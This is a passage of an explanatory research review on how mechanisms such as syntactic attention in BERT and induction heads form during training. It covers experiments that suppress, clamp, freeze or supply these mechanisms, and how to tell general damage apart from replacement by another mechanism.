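When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention for only 3,000 steps, the networks went on to develop it sooner and more strongly than ordinary networks. Their loss was also slightly lower at 100,000 steps, although this advantage had disappeared by 300,000. If syntactic attention were simply a prerequisite, blocking it briefly should bring no benefit.

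The likely reason is that syntactic attention competes with another way of making predictions. When syntactic attention is suppressed, the loss drops early, at about 6,000 steps, as the network learns what the researchers call an alternative strategy. This strategy seems to use more distant words, since the network improved first at predictions with long contexts and later at those with short ones. Ordinary networks learn less of it early on, perhaps because syntactic attention displaces it. Parts of the strategy may also help the network develop syntactic attention later.

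The longer syntactic attention was suppressed, the later and weaker its rise, and after long enough suppression it didn't rise even once the penalty had ended. Yet networks released well after the early drop suffered only limited damage to their grammar, while those released during the drop did worst. The pattern was the same when the researchers tested every network 50,000 steps after its release, so unequal recovery time doesn't explain it. An experimenter who released networks only during the drop would have greatly overestimated how much grammar depends on syntactic attention.

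Across 25 ordinary BERT runs, the strength of syntactic attention did not predict BLiMP scores. This is only weak evidence against syntactic attention being a prerequisite for grammatical ability, because the attention may only need to reach a certain level. In the networks with promoted attention, grammatical ability began improving rapidly before syntactic attention had stopped growing.

### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

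If a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again, an induction head makes "Potter" more probable as the next token. It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which marks each token with the one before it, so "Potter" is marked with "Harry". The induction head attends to the token whose mark matches the current token, then copies that token.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how induction heads form in a two-layer transformer. Each input showed two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third character of the same kind as one of them, which the network had to label. Labels were assigned at random for each input, so the network could succeed only by finding the matching character earlier in the input. It first learned to pick one of the two labels in the input, which is right half the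 time. After a plateau, its accuracy rose abruptly to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

The researchers clamped parts of the circuit to find out what was delaying learning. At every training step, they replaced chosen internal signals with those a perfect mechanism would produce, while the rest of the network learned as usual. They did this instead of copying weights from a trained network, which would have been simpler, because the second layer must learn where in the first layer's output to find each piece of information, and those locations depend on the random starting weights. Learning was much slower with first-layer weights copied from a network that had different starting weights than with those from a network that had identical ones.

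The clamping experiments used a network with a single active head in the second layer.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Abrupt, over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer step | Matching and copying | Abrupt, over about 75,000 |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then over about 50,000 |
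| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth |

Attention to the previous token, which researchers often track as a sign of progress, hardly limited the timing. The delay came from three parts that had to develop together: the whole first-layer step, matching, and copying. As with the three-bit product earlier, the training signal for each part is weak until the others work, so the parts help one another develop, and none has to be complete before the next begins.

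The part that causes most of the delay depends on the data. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of character, matching took longer to learn, and when they used more labels, copying did. Each change left the other part unaffected but still delayed the whole circuit.

Supplying a mechanism can also slow learning. When the researchers forced all the first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, the network learned much more slowly, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. Taken alone, that result would have suggested that previous-token attention hinders induction.

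*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an even simpler model, reduced to 19 adjustable quantities, three of which make up the induction head. The head formed slightly sooner when the researchers removed the other 16, so none of those was a prerequisite.

### Freezing a layer

In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) froze the weights of one layer at a time during training. Their transformer had four layers and about 2 million weights, and it learned a game in which potions transform stones. The eight stones are arranged at the corners of a cube, and each potion turns a stone into one at an adjacent corner. There are three pairs of potions, and the two potions in each pair have opposite effects. The prompt shows what two of the pairs do, and the model must work out the third.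 The two known pairs can only transform a stone into others in the same half of the cube, and the answer is always in the other half.

Saha and colleagues split this task into three sub-skills, whose accuracies multiply to give the accuracy on the whole task. The values in the last column hold if the model still guesses at whatever it has not yet learned.

| Sub-skill | Passes through the data | Accuracy on the whole task afterwards |
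|---|---|---|
| Naming one of the game's eight stones, out of 108 possible ones | 20–100 | 12.5% |
| Picking the right stone within the correct half | 100–240 | 50% |
| Picking the correct half | 220–320 | 100% |

The model learned the finer choice before the coarser one. Each stone's reward value helps identify its neighbours, and the answer is always a neighbour of the starting stone. But two of the three neighbours lie in the wrong half, so as the model learned to pick neighbours, it temporarily got worse at picking the correct half.

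Freezing a transformer layer soon after the model had learned the first sub-skill delayed the other two. Picking the correct half was delayed most, and in some runs the model never learned it within 1,000 passes. Freezing the same layers late enough made no noticeable difference, and freezing the layer that turns tokens into numbers had little effect, so freezing is not harmful in itself.

However, a frozen layer keeps what it has already learned, including its part in the first sub-skill. The experiment shows that the later sub-skills need further changes in several layers, but not that they need the first sub-skill. To test that, an experimenter would have to block the first sub-skill.

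### Larger language models

Olsson et al. (2022) proposed that language models acquire many kinds of in-context learning, which is picking up a task from examples in the prompt, when induction heads suddenly form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues tested this in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), using models with 1 billion weights. They removed the training signal that encourages the heads to form, rather than blocking the heads directly, by dropping from the loss every token that completes a pair already seen in the passage. This affected 31.7% of the training tokens.

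In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads became strong at finding earlier matches, compared with one in the treated model. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, and the treated model did so 13.3% of the time. A third model, trained with the same number of targets removed at random, scored 93.5%, so the treated model's low score was due to which targets were removed, not how many.

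The researchers then gave the models 34 tasks that copying can't solve, such as answering "Cairo" after "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt". When the answer didn't appear in the prompt's examples, both models began to learn these tasks at about the same time. The treated model finished with an average score of 22.1%, compared with 15.1% for the ordinary one. Models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

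The sudden formation of many strong induction heads is therefore not a strict prerequisite for these tasks. A weaker version of the mechanism might still be one, since one strong head remained. This is less likely given the results of a stricter treatment, which dropped 52.5% of the targets and cut copying accuracy by 89% instead of 66%. Of the 26 tasks on which the resulting model and the ordinary one clearly differed, the treated model still did better on 16. But accuracy was low for every model, so harder forms of in-context learning may depend on induction heads in ways that wouldn't show up on these tasks.

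In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the reverse by supplying a mechanism early. In Pythia models with up to 410 million weights, they found the checkpoints just before and just after a model first solved a given prompt. They then gave the earlier checkpoint the later one's attention patterns in up to 16 heads, which recovered most of the improvement. The rest of what the model needed was evidently already in place. But this again tests execution, because it involves no further training.

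In a separate experiment, the researchers did intervene during training. Each output bit was the parity of three of the 16 input bits, and they biased every attention head towards the right bits from the start. The network learned almost at once, without the usual plateaus. Supplying attention helped far more than it had in the previous-token experiment, presumably because finding the right bits is most of the difficulty of learning a parity.

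### Damage and replacement

Blocking a mechanism can mislead researchers in two ways. The block may disrupt training in general, so a later ability fails to form even though it never depended on the mechanism. Or another mechanism may replace the blocked one, so the ability still forms even though ordinary networks rely on the blocked mechanism for it.

Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one of the eight second-layer heads active. Every head could learn the task alone, though more slowly than all eight together. Blocking the head that is normally strongest would therefore show that the network can learn the task without that head, but not that it can do so without induction, because another head would do the induction instead.

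Suppose an experimenter blocks mechanism A and watches for ability B. Further runs can separate the possibilities:

| Intervention | A is strictly necessary | The block only does general damage | Another mechanism can replace A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | B never forms | B is late or absent, and so are unrelated abilities | B forms, perhaps late |
| Block something unrelated equally strongly | B forms on time | B is late or absent | B forms on time |
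| Block A and its likely replacement | B never forms | B is late or absent | B never forms if nothing else can take over |

Şahin and colleagues also removed targets at random, which is a control of the second kind. General damage could not explain their main result anyway, which was that an ability survived.

Another check is to change when A forms. If B depends on A, B should follow A whether A comes early or late. Chen and colleagues report that grammar consistently improved after syntactic attention appeared, even when they changed when the attention appeared. This makes general damage a less likely explanation, although the timing of something else the penalty suppressed could have shifted along with the attention. Supplying A early is a further test, since a disturbance would rarely make B form sooner.

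Replacement is harder to rule out because the experimenter has to know which substitute to look for. In BERT, the obvious candidate is the strategy that draws on more distant words. If blocking both this strategy and syntactic attention reduced BLiMP scores to chance, while equally strong blocks on other mechanisms did not, the network would need at least one of the two, but neither would be a strict prerequisite.
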